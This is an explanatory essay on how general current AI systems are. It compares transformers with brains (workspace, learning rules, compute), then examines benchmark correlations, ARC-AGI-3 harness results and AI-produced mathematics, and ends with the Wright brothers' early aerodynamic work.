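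The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named the franc instead of the peseta as the currency used before the euro. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing most of the J-space similarly left the model fluent but much worse at complex reasoning.

Learning to predict text appears to be enough to produce this arrangement, which nobody designed. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a model that had not yet been trained on instructions or human ratings.

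Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They also suggested further tests to the Anthropic team. In one, the model read a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country it implied or a different country. Removing "France" from the early layers of the workspace barely affected how well the model named France when that was the right answer. But when the model had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The workspace therefore seems to matter most when the model has to override an automatic response, much as the front of the cortex does in people.

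Transformers and brains also differ greatly. The brain sustains a thought by sending signals round in loops, which a transformer lacks within a pass, so it has to write out a chain of thought. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, while the J-space contains about 25 active words, although these seem to represent only about six distinct ideas. Attention can also retrieve earlier results from the text without loss, so the model has less need to hold them in working memory.

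In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, and a stimulus that is too weak fades without entering. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation when the evidence was ambiguous, but they haven't established that entry is as sharp or as competitive as in the brain. Their method also detects only concepts with single-token names, and they don't know how the J-space changes with a model's size. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

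This is better evidence of shared generality than a brain score because, according to the theory, the workspace exists to combine abilities for new tasks. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that both brains and machines may develop a workspace when they have to link steps of reasoning and reuse the results. But they think other animals have one too, and no other animal does science. A workspace may be necessary for human-level generality but far from sufficient.

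### How connections change

The likeness is weaker when it comes to learning. Backpropagation calculates how much each unit in a network contributed to the final error:

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σ wₖⱼ δₖ

δⱼ is the error assigned to unit j, the δₖ are the errors of the units it feeds into, and wₖⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit k. f′(aⱼ) is how sensitive the unit's output is to its total input. Training changes each incoming weight in proportion to δⱼ times the signal that arrived through that connection.

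Backpropagation would be difficult for a brain because it uses the same weights to carry signals forward and errors back, while a synapse normally transmits one way. A brain that used this method would need a second set of connections with matching strengths, and a way to keep them matched. Hebb's rule avoids the problem because each synapse needs only information from the two neurons it connects, but the rule alone doesn't take into account whether strengthening a synapse would reduce an error somewhere else.

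The obstacle is smaller than it once seemed. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections. The network still learned, because its forward weights adapted until the random feedback became useful. However, Bartunov and colleagues tested this and other brain-inspired methods on harder image-recognition tasks in 2018, and the methods did much worse than backpropagation.

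Some synapses also change in a way that resembles neither backpropagation nor Hebb's simple rule. In 2017 Bittner and colleagues found that one long electrical event in a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus could make the neuron respond to a particular place from then on. The event strengthened inputs that were active several seconds before or after it, so the neurons didn't have to fire together. Learning from a single experience is very different from LLM training, which makes an enormous number of small adjustments.

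*Brain-AI convergence* describes proposals that the sensory cortex learns without labels, and an LLM's first stage of training also uses none. If the cortex learns by predicting its input, people who emphasise the likeness can argue that the two solve a similar problem, even if their synapses and weights change by different rules. But a network that learned only to predict the weather would also have that in common with the cortex.

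A different learning rule doesn't by itself make the transformer narrow. Its lack of continual learning is a more serious difference, and researchers have tried to address this by updating the weights after training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material about a passage and then learn from it. The model correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% when they trained it on the passages alone. It still tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

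Lin and colleagues had more success against forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a transformer a large table of memory slots and, when it learned new facts, changed only the slots that those facts used unusually heavily. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. When they let all the weights change instead, the score fell by 89%, and the model learned the new facts no better. This suggests that at least some forgetting comes from how developers update a transformer rather than from its design. But learning a list of facts is much easier to arrange than learning a job over several months, when nobody has decided in advance what the model should remember.

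### A child's words and a model's tokens

Since 2023, competitors in the BabyLM Challenge have trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters, or 10 million in a smaller category. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want to make training more efficient and to produce models that help researchers learn more about people.

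The comparison with a child favors the models in one respect. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules don't limit computation and let models go through the text ten times. A model in the larger category can therefore process a billion words, though only 100 million of them are new.

GPT-BERT won both categories in 2024. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) describes it as a hybrid. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden during training. In 2025 the organisers ranked models separately for language tasks and for likeness to people. The winner on language tasks in the smaller category learned by filling in hidden words, and its training adjusted which words to hide as it went.

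*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which cover grammar, basic knowledge of the world and keeping track of objects in a story. Two others measure likeness to people more directly. One checks whether people read more slowly at words the model predicts poorly, and the other compares the order in which models and children learn words.

The competition has also expanded to other languages. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports entries from 18 teams. The system that won the language-understanding category with 60.99 points scored 33.29 on human-like processing, where the top score was 33.96. The system with that top score had no results on the other tasks, so the contest doesn't show whether more human-like processing goes with better understanding.

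BabyLM shows that a transformer can learn a good deal of grammar without an internet's worth of text. Hadidi and colleagues attribute a related claim to a study by Hosseini and colleagues, that models trained on about as much language as a child encounters still have high brain scores. But that study split its recordings at random, so the scores need checking.

Leading LLMs train on a completely different scale. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so this is equivalent to about 27 trillion words:

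27,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 270,000

The model's training text was therefore about 270,000 times as large as a child's 100 million words. The conversion is rough because the text includes computer code and more than a hundred languages.

This ratio measures sample efficiency only indirectly, because the two learners end up with different knowledge. No child learns to write in a hundred languages or to recall obscure case law. Children also learn from what they see, touch and do, which a word count leaves out. But blind children also learn to speak fluently, so visual data can't fully explain the gap. People probably also inherit something that helps them learn language. According to *Brain-AI convergence*, researchers long believed that the core of language was innate, but recent work has challenged that belief by showing that systems can learn some functions once thought unlearnable.

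The measured gap between transformers and children on grammar has narrowed a great deal. But grammar is only one task, and probably one of the best suited to a system that learns from text. Nobody has run an equivalent competition for the rest of what an adult can do, in which a model would have to learn a trade, a city and the habits of its colleagues from no more experience than one person gets.

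### How much the brain computes

Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Each operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. The brain doesn't do arithmetic in this form, so its computation can't be compared with a computer's by counting operations in both. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, instead estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software.

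One of his methods is to count the signals that cross synapses. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a neuron fires on average 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what matters about each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a 10,000-fold range.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a copy would need. The low figure may be enough if a synapse's effect is close to a simple multiplication, but a copy would need more compute if slow chemical changes or the branching shape of the neuron matter. Carlsmith also used other methods, including estimates from artificial vision systems and from the physical limits on what the brain can do with its energy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and gave a less than 10%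 chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary.

This uncertainty also applies to the milestone in Kokotajlo's argument, a brain-sized network that trains for a human lifetime. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain's total computation over that time is about a billion times its computation per second. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

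| Estimate for the brain (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Llama 3.1's training compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 3,800 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 38 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 38% as much |

On the middle estimate of the brain's computation, training Llama 3.1 took far more computation than a person's brain does in thirty years, yet the model couldn't do most of what a thirty-year-old can. This counts against the view that computation alone is enough for general intelligence, though people who hold that view could reply that the high estimate is right or that the network was too small.

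Even equal computation wouldn't be evidence that transformers and brains are both general. By any of these estimates, a weather simulation can use as many operations as a brain, but it only forecasts the weather.

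## How far the abilities of current systems spread beyond their training

A network that resembles the brain, or does as much computing, could still be a narrow tool. A more direct test of generality is what a system can do outside its training. An LLM that writes essays and code and proves theorems may be applying one general ability to all three, or it may have learned three separate skills because its developers supplied material for each. Nobody can tell which from its performance on familiar tasks, but the difference should appear on a kind of task it wasn't trained for.

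### Why benchmark scores rise together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a company releases a better model, it usually improves on many benchmarks at once, including some that seem to have little in common. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in mathematics, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in coding. Four of the models move by one place between the rankings, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.

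Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor behind these correlations. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. That sum captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions.

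A second sum was barely distinguishable from what random numbers would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, a pattern the analyst didn't recognise until a colleague pointed it out.

A strong common factor makes it reasonable to summarise models with a single number, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. But the factor does not by itself show general intelligence. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in this sense describes correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities. The scores of a range of pocket calculators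 on addition, division and square roots could have a strong common factor, and each calculator would still be a narrow tool.

Researchers disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one that year. According to the blog, such conflicts arise partly because sets of tests leave out relevant abilities. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warned that overall scores contain substantial measurement noise, so small differences in rank may mean nothing.

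### How scale can imitate a general ability

Some of the common factor probably comes from scale. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) proposed that a few numbers, extracted from ordinary benchmark scores, describe what a language model can do, and that these numbers depend on the computation used in training. For a single number, the relation is

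S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's capability and C is its training computation. The values of θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same computation.

If every score rises with computation, the scores will correlate even when the skills behind them are unrelated. Suppose a model's mathematics score is L + m and its coding score is L + p, where L stands for the effect of computation. The other two terms, m and p, are independent of L and of each other, and each has a variance of 1. If V is the variance of L across the models, the correlation between the two scores is

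r = V / (V + 1)

Among models from many years, with very different amounts of computation, V might be 9, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models of similar size, V might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The two skills are equally independent in both cases. The high correlation would appear even if each company sold two separate networks under one name, as long as richer companies made both networks larger.

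Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's measurements, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can more easily differ from those on other tests when a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024. The principal component analysis may also make the common factor look stronger than it is, because most models have scores on only some of the tests and the analyst estimated the missing scores from the models with the most similar results.

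Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want every ability. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, whereas early LLMs trained on miscellaneous web text overtook many systems built for a single language task.

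The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use. If one ability governed both these skills and advanced mathematics, its models should have become equally exceptional at mathematics, but they did not. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This spending would be strange if improvement in one field carried over fully to the rest, but it would make sense if improvement carried over partly, or if specialised material were the best way to raise general ability. Benchmarks of familiar skills can't distinguish between these explanations.

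### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player rotates, lengthens and shortens parts of a mechanism. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

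According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. AI systems lose marks for using more actions than that, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

The best AI score at the March release was 0.50%, after the foundation rescored the early results. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing context.

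ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems learned to finish the games. With OpenAI's methods, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The number of actions measures experience, so this result bears on sample efficiency and on Byrnes's example of a person learning to steer an unfamiliar robot. An LLM can now learn the controls of an unfamiliar game with less practice than a typical person needs. However, the games are far simpler than a trade, and their rules never change.

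It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private but publishes others of the same kind, and a developer could build thousands more for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that training data increasingly targeted earlier versions of the test. A little evidence suggests that practising on the public games isn't enough. In a contest for independent developers, described by ARC Prize (2026), one prize-winning entrant found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the official score. A company with much more computation might cover the whole range of games better, and outsiders don't know how much training of this kind Astra had, if any.

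ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its standard for AGI is the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and the games cover only a small, closed set of those skills.

### Whether the harness belongs to the tool

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model keeps between turns. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed the record when it became too long. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

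| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the bottom row. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and other outlets had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses.

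TNW's title goes too far, though. OpenAI had already tried the same two features with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold improvement. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%. The harness greatly improved both models' scores, but it can't alone explain Astra's near-perfect score.

There is a good case for counting the Provider Adapter as part of the tool. Customers can use the features it relies on, and it contains no information about the games. People taking a test also don't have most of their thoughts erased after every move. On this view, the Standard harness measured how well Astra could keep notes, and some of Astra's failures there were unrelated to learning the rules.

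ARC Prize reasonably answers that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. That harness gives the model everything it needs to solve each game, and deciding what to write down is itself a useful skill. A shared harness also lets people compare models from different companies. The foundation now publishes both results.

As with the combined oven, the test of generality is whether an engineer has to step in when the task changes. A memory system that works unaltered for every game and for other kinds of work can fairly count as part of a general tool, but a map-reader that engineers add for mazes can't, because the next game may have no maze. Gemini's Pokémon run is a doubtful case because its developers adjusted the harness while it played.

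Astra can also build such equipment itself. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For the maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. In this respect, Astra is more like the cook who buys an ice cream maker than the oven that can't make ice cream. The human players had no computer to program, so comparing their results with Astra's isn't fair, but this is evidence that Astra can extend its own abilities without waiting for an engineer, at least in small games.

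### Problems nobody had solved

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to set problems that nobody has solved. By the summer of 2026, AI companies had announced solutions to several open problems in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that most of this evidence did not come from controlled conditions. Like METR, he noted that people mostly report the successes. Companies also often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much people helped, and parts of the solution may already exist in papers the model has read.

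Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to address these complaints. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open, he chose 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and no help from people. It had no internet access, but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

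GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Each attempt cost about $300, so the cost per solution was roughly $10,000, including failed attempts. Astra also solved a third problem during the run, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over budget.

Further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, cost more than $220,000 altogether and brought Astra's total to five solved problems. The newly solved problems included the one on which it had gone over budget, which Erdős posed in 1931. It asks how tightly packed a set of whole numbers can be if no two different groups of them have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that no such set could be more tightly packed than the powers of two by more than some fixed factor.

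Astra does not seem to have been retrieving solutions, because nobody had published one and Astra didn't always give the same argument when it solved the same problem several times. On Bloom's first reading, its four proofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments. But a new solution can still be a small variation on known methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to tell whether it is.

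The low score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a theorem that the written proof could cite.

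The benchmark was out of date within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that a single AI agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. If so, people gave the model much less guidance than critics had suspected in earlier cases. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance they contained.

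According to the same article, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems, because OpenAI chose its own problems, counted partial progress and published only what it considered significant.

Some of the results have been checked more thoroughly than others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician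 at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

After Lean verifies a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in the file is the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The proof that OpenAI announced in September for a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, shows why the first check is necessary. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

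Understanding the proofs takes even longer. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The result had removed technical obstacles from his work, but nobody had yet verified it, and he wasn't sure anyone understood it.

Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, a few hundred correct ones would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond its examples within mathematics, and would count against the idea that LLMs only repeat what people have written. They would be weaker evidence of general ability, because mathematics is unusually easy to train for. Developers can generate endless problems and check the answers with software, which they can't do for running a restaurant. A model might become extremely good at searching for proofs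 without learning anything that would help it run a restaurant.

Solving a problem also differs from finding one worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Litt, who writes that in his own work discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Finding problems is also closer to what Benson-Tilsen means by originating an idea. There is a hint that OpenAI's model does some of this. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

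In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the million-dollar problem in Byrnes's example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof in a simpler branch of mathematics and found a chain of transformations to replace a step that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He has published 17 million lines of Lean code but no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups soon declared "full confidence" in the code, though further scrutiny was still to come.

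If the proof is correct, it is a greater achievement than any of the Erdős solutions. But it is harder to use as evidence of the model's abilities, because Alpöge, one of the most accomplished mathematicians of his generation, chose the approach. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got with a different partner or alone.

### Research that software can't score

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tests AI agents on work whose quality is a matter of judgement. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

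Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the agents ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra. The original authors may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the split between engineering and research is what one would expect if abilities grow fastest where software can check the work. Software can detect whether a program runs or crashes, but researchers have to argue about whether an experiment answers the question.

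Someone who believes in a single general ability could reply that open-ended research is harder for people as well as for models. Many good programmers would also fail to produce a paper that experts accepted. To test that reply, researchers would need tasks that people find equally hard, some with answers that software can check and some without. If models did equally well on both kinds, that would suggest the failures in this study were due to ordinary difficulty. Much worse results on the tasks that software can't check would look more like the effect of separate training.

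### Telling transfer from broader training

Transfer is improvement on tasks outside a system's training, so measuring it requires knowing what the training contained as well as how the system scores. A model that does well at a hundred kinds of work might have trained on ten of them and transferred what it learned to the rest, or it might have trained on all hundred.

Developers could test this by holding out a whole family of tasks. They would take a model with a score of b on that family and make two copies. One copy would train on every other family and the second on the held-out family itself, with the same amount of computation. If their scores on the held-out family are then h and d, the share of the gain that came from transfer is

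t = (h − b) / (d − b)

If the model starts at 20%, reaches 35% after training on everything else and would reach 60% after direct training, it has gained 15 of the 40 points that direct training would add, so t is 0.375. Values near zero for most families would mean that developers have to train each skill separately. Values near one would suggest a general ability.

The answer depends on how researchers divide tasks into families. Leaving out geometry but training on algebra is a much easier test than leaving out all of mathematics. The text used in the first stage of training includes something about nearly every human activity, so the experiment would measure transfer only from the later stages. Researchers can run it on small open models, but larger models may transfer more, and only a few companies can afford to repeat the later training of a leading model.

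Disclosing more about training data would take fewer resources. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. But, as it says, outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data is secret. For ARC-AGI-3, it would help to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on games without instructions, how many, and how similar they were to the benchmark's games. An independent auditor could answer such questions without releasing the data. Epoch AI plans to drop any Erdős problem from comparisons once its solution could have entered a model's training. This would deal with leaked answers but not with practice on similar problems.

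Learning curves would show how much a system improves on the job, which a single score can't. Suppose system A handles 70% of an office's requests correctly on its first day and 72% after a month, while system B starts at 40% and reaches 85%. A one-day test would rank A first, probably because A had more relevant training, but B learned more during the month. The action counts in ARC-AGI-3 measure this kind of learning within a game. Researchers could also measure it over weeks of ordinary work, mixing in older tasks to check for forgetting. New human employees could do the same job under the same conditions, because without that comparison researchers wouldn't know how much there was to learn in a month.

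## How early aviation found out which designs would fly

Researchers can't yet tell from measurements of a new AI design how general it will become. In the 1890s engineers couldn't tell which flying machines would fly either, although some had spent fortunes on the problem and others had died working on it. By October 1905 Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, had a machine that could fly for miles. What the Wrights lacked at the start and how they got it matter because forecasters such as Kokotajlo use flight as a guide to AI.

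### The rival designs

Flapping was the oldest idea, and a natural one, since every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings. But soaring birds stay up for hours while hardly moving their wings. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) attributed this to rising air. He added that people who watch a bird notice the flapping and miss the balancing, which takes most of the bird's attention.

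Wright and Wright recall in *The Early History of the Airplane* that inventors who preferred fixed wings belonged to two schools. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, and Hiram Maxim, who had invented a machine gun, concentrated on powered flight. Otto Lilienthal in Germany and the American engineer Octave Chanute wanted to learn to glide first.

Each school had some evidence on its side. Wright's lecture mentions an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that lifted off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour. But nobody could balance or steer it, and Maxim gave up after spending $100,000. Clément Ader's steam aircraft, which the French government paid for, also failed. Langley flew unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896 and then began a full-sized version, the Aerodrome, for the United States government. It fell into the Potomac River twice in 1903. *Langley Memoir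 on Mechanical Flight*, by Langley and Manly, covers work from 1887 to that year.

Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides from hilltops, a few longer than 1,000 feet, and balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights estimated that these glides added up to only five hours in the air over five years. Wilbur said no sensible person would ride a bicycle through a crowded city after practicing for five hours, ten seconds at a time. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and a crash killed his English follower Percy Pilcher a few years later.

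When the Wrights were making flights of several minutes in 1904, local reporters took little interest because they knew that airships had flown for longer and saw no essential difference between airships and airplanes.

An engineer could have explained the difference between an airship and a plane. Gas holds up an airship, while a plane's wings must keep moving through the air. Wright said that doubling an airship's speed would take eight times the engine power and four times the fuel per mile, but that doubling a plane's speed would take less than twice the power. The line between these two tools followed from how they worked, as with the microwave and the grill. It showed that planes would be better for fast travel, but not whether anyone could build one.

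Informed people could disagree about which designs would fly because every failure had several possible explanations. Maxim's machine might have needed better controls or a practised pilot, or the whole approach might have been hopeless. The basic measurements were also bad. Recognised authorities differed by 50% on the simplest one, the force of the wind against a flat plate facing it. By 1900 the public had seen so many failures that it classed people who believed in flight with inventors of perpetual motion machines.

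### The lift equation

The Wrights began by trusting the published figures. According to NASA, designers at the time calculated a wing's lift with the equation

L = k S V² C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing's area in square feet, and V is its airspeed in miles per hour. The coefficient k is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate facing it. C is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

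Suppose a wing has an area of 290 square feet, the wind blows at 20 miles an hour and C is 0.5. With the value of k that most designers accepted, 0.005, the equation predicts 290 pounds of lift. With the value the Wrights later settled on, 0.0033, it predicts 191 pounds. A designer who used the higher value would therefore overestimate the lift by 99 pounds, which is most of the weight of a pilot.

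The Wrights' first glider, in 1900, was supposed to carry a man in a wind of about 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted up 3°, but it needed about 25 miles an hour and a tilt of nearly 20°. For 1901 they increased the wing area from 165 to 308 square feet, about twice that of Lilienthal's glider. They expected it to lift 240 pounds, including the pilot, in a wind of 17 miles an hour at 3°. Lilienthal's table gave a C of 0.545 for that angle, so the equation predicts 243 pounds. On the beach at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the glider couldn't lift even its own 100 pounds under those conditions. Wright estimated the real lift at barely a third of the calculated amount.

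The brothers first suspected that air was leaking through the cloth. They made two small wings, sealed one and found no difference. By September Wright had four other explanations. He thought their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, the accepted k was at least 20% too large, and Lilienthal's C was nearly 50% higher than their own first measurements suggested. He also thought two wings, one above the other, lifted less than a single wing of the same total area. The table applies the first three corrections in turn, using the later value of 0.0033 for k.

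| Calculation for the 1901 glider | k | Wind (mph) | C | Predicted lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the Wrights designed it | 0.005 | 17 | 0.545 | 243 lb |
| With k corrected | 0.0033 | 17 | 0.545 | 160 lb |
| With the wind speed corrected too | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.545 | 121 lb |
| With C corrected too | 0.0033 | 14.8 | 0.363 | 81 lb |

The last figure is a third of the first, as Wright had observed. The match is partly luck, since his corrections were rough and the table ignores the effect of stacking the wings. But it shows that correcting the famous coefficient alone would not have been enough, because three moderate errors, all in the same direction, made a reasonable design look hopeless.

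Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA, so a history quoted by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission goes too far when it says k had gone unquestioned for almost 150 years. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from 1901, Wright noted that Langley and the Weather Bureau had already found a value of about 0.0032, close to the modern value of 0.00326. An accurate value was therefore available, but a newcomer had no way to know which authority to believe.

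### Testing small wings

The Wrights next tested Lilienthal's table without using k. They laid a bicycle wheel on its side and mounted two small surfaces on the rim, a curved wing of one square foot and a flat plate two-thirds as large, facing the wind. Both surfaces met the same wind, so k and V cancelled out. If Lilienthal was right, the two forces would balance with the wing at 5°. Wilbur reported in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901) that the wing had to be at 18°.

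The wheel was too crude for accurate measurements, so that autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel. Inside it, a balance compared the lift of a model wing with the force on a flat plate. They measured nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0° to 45° in steps of 2.5°, which comes to about 900 readings.

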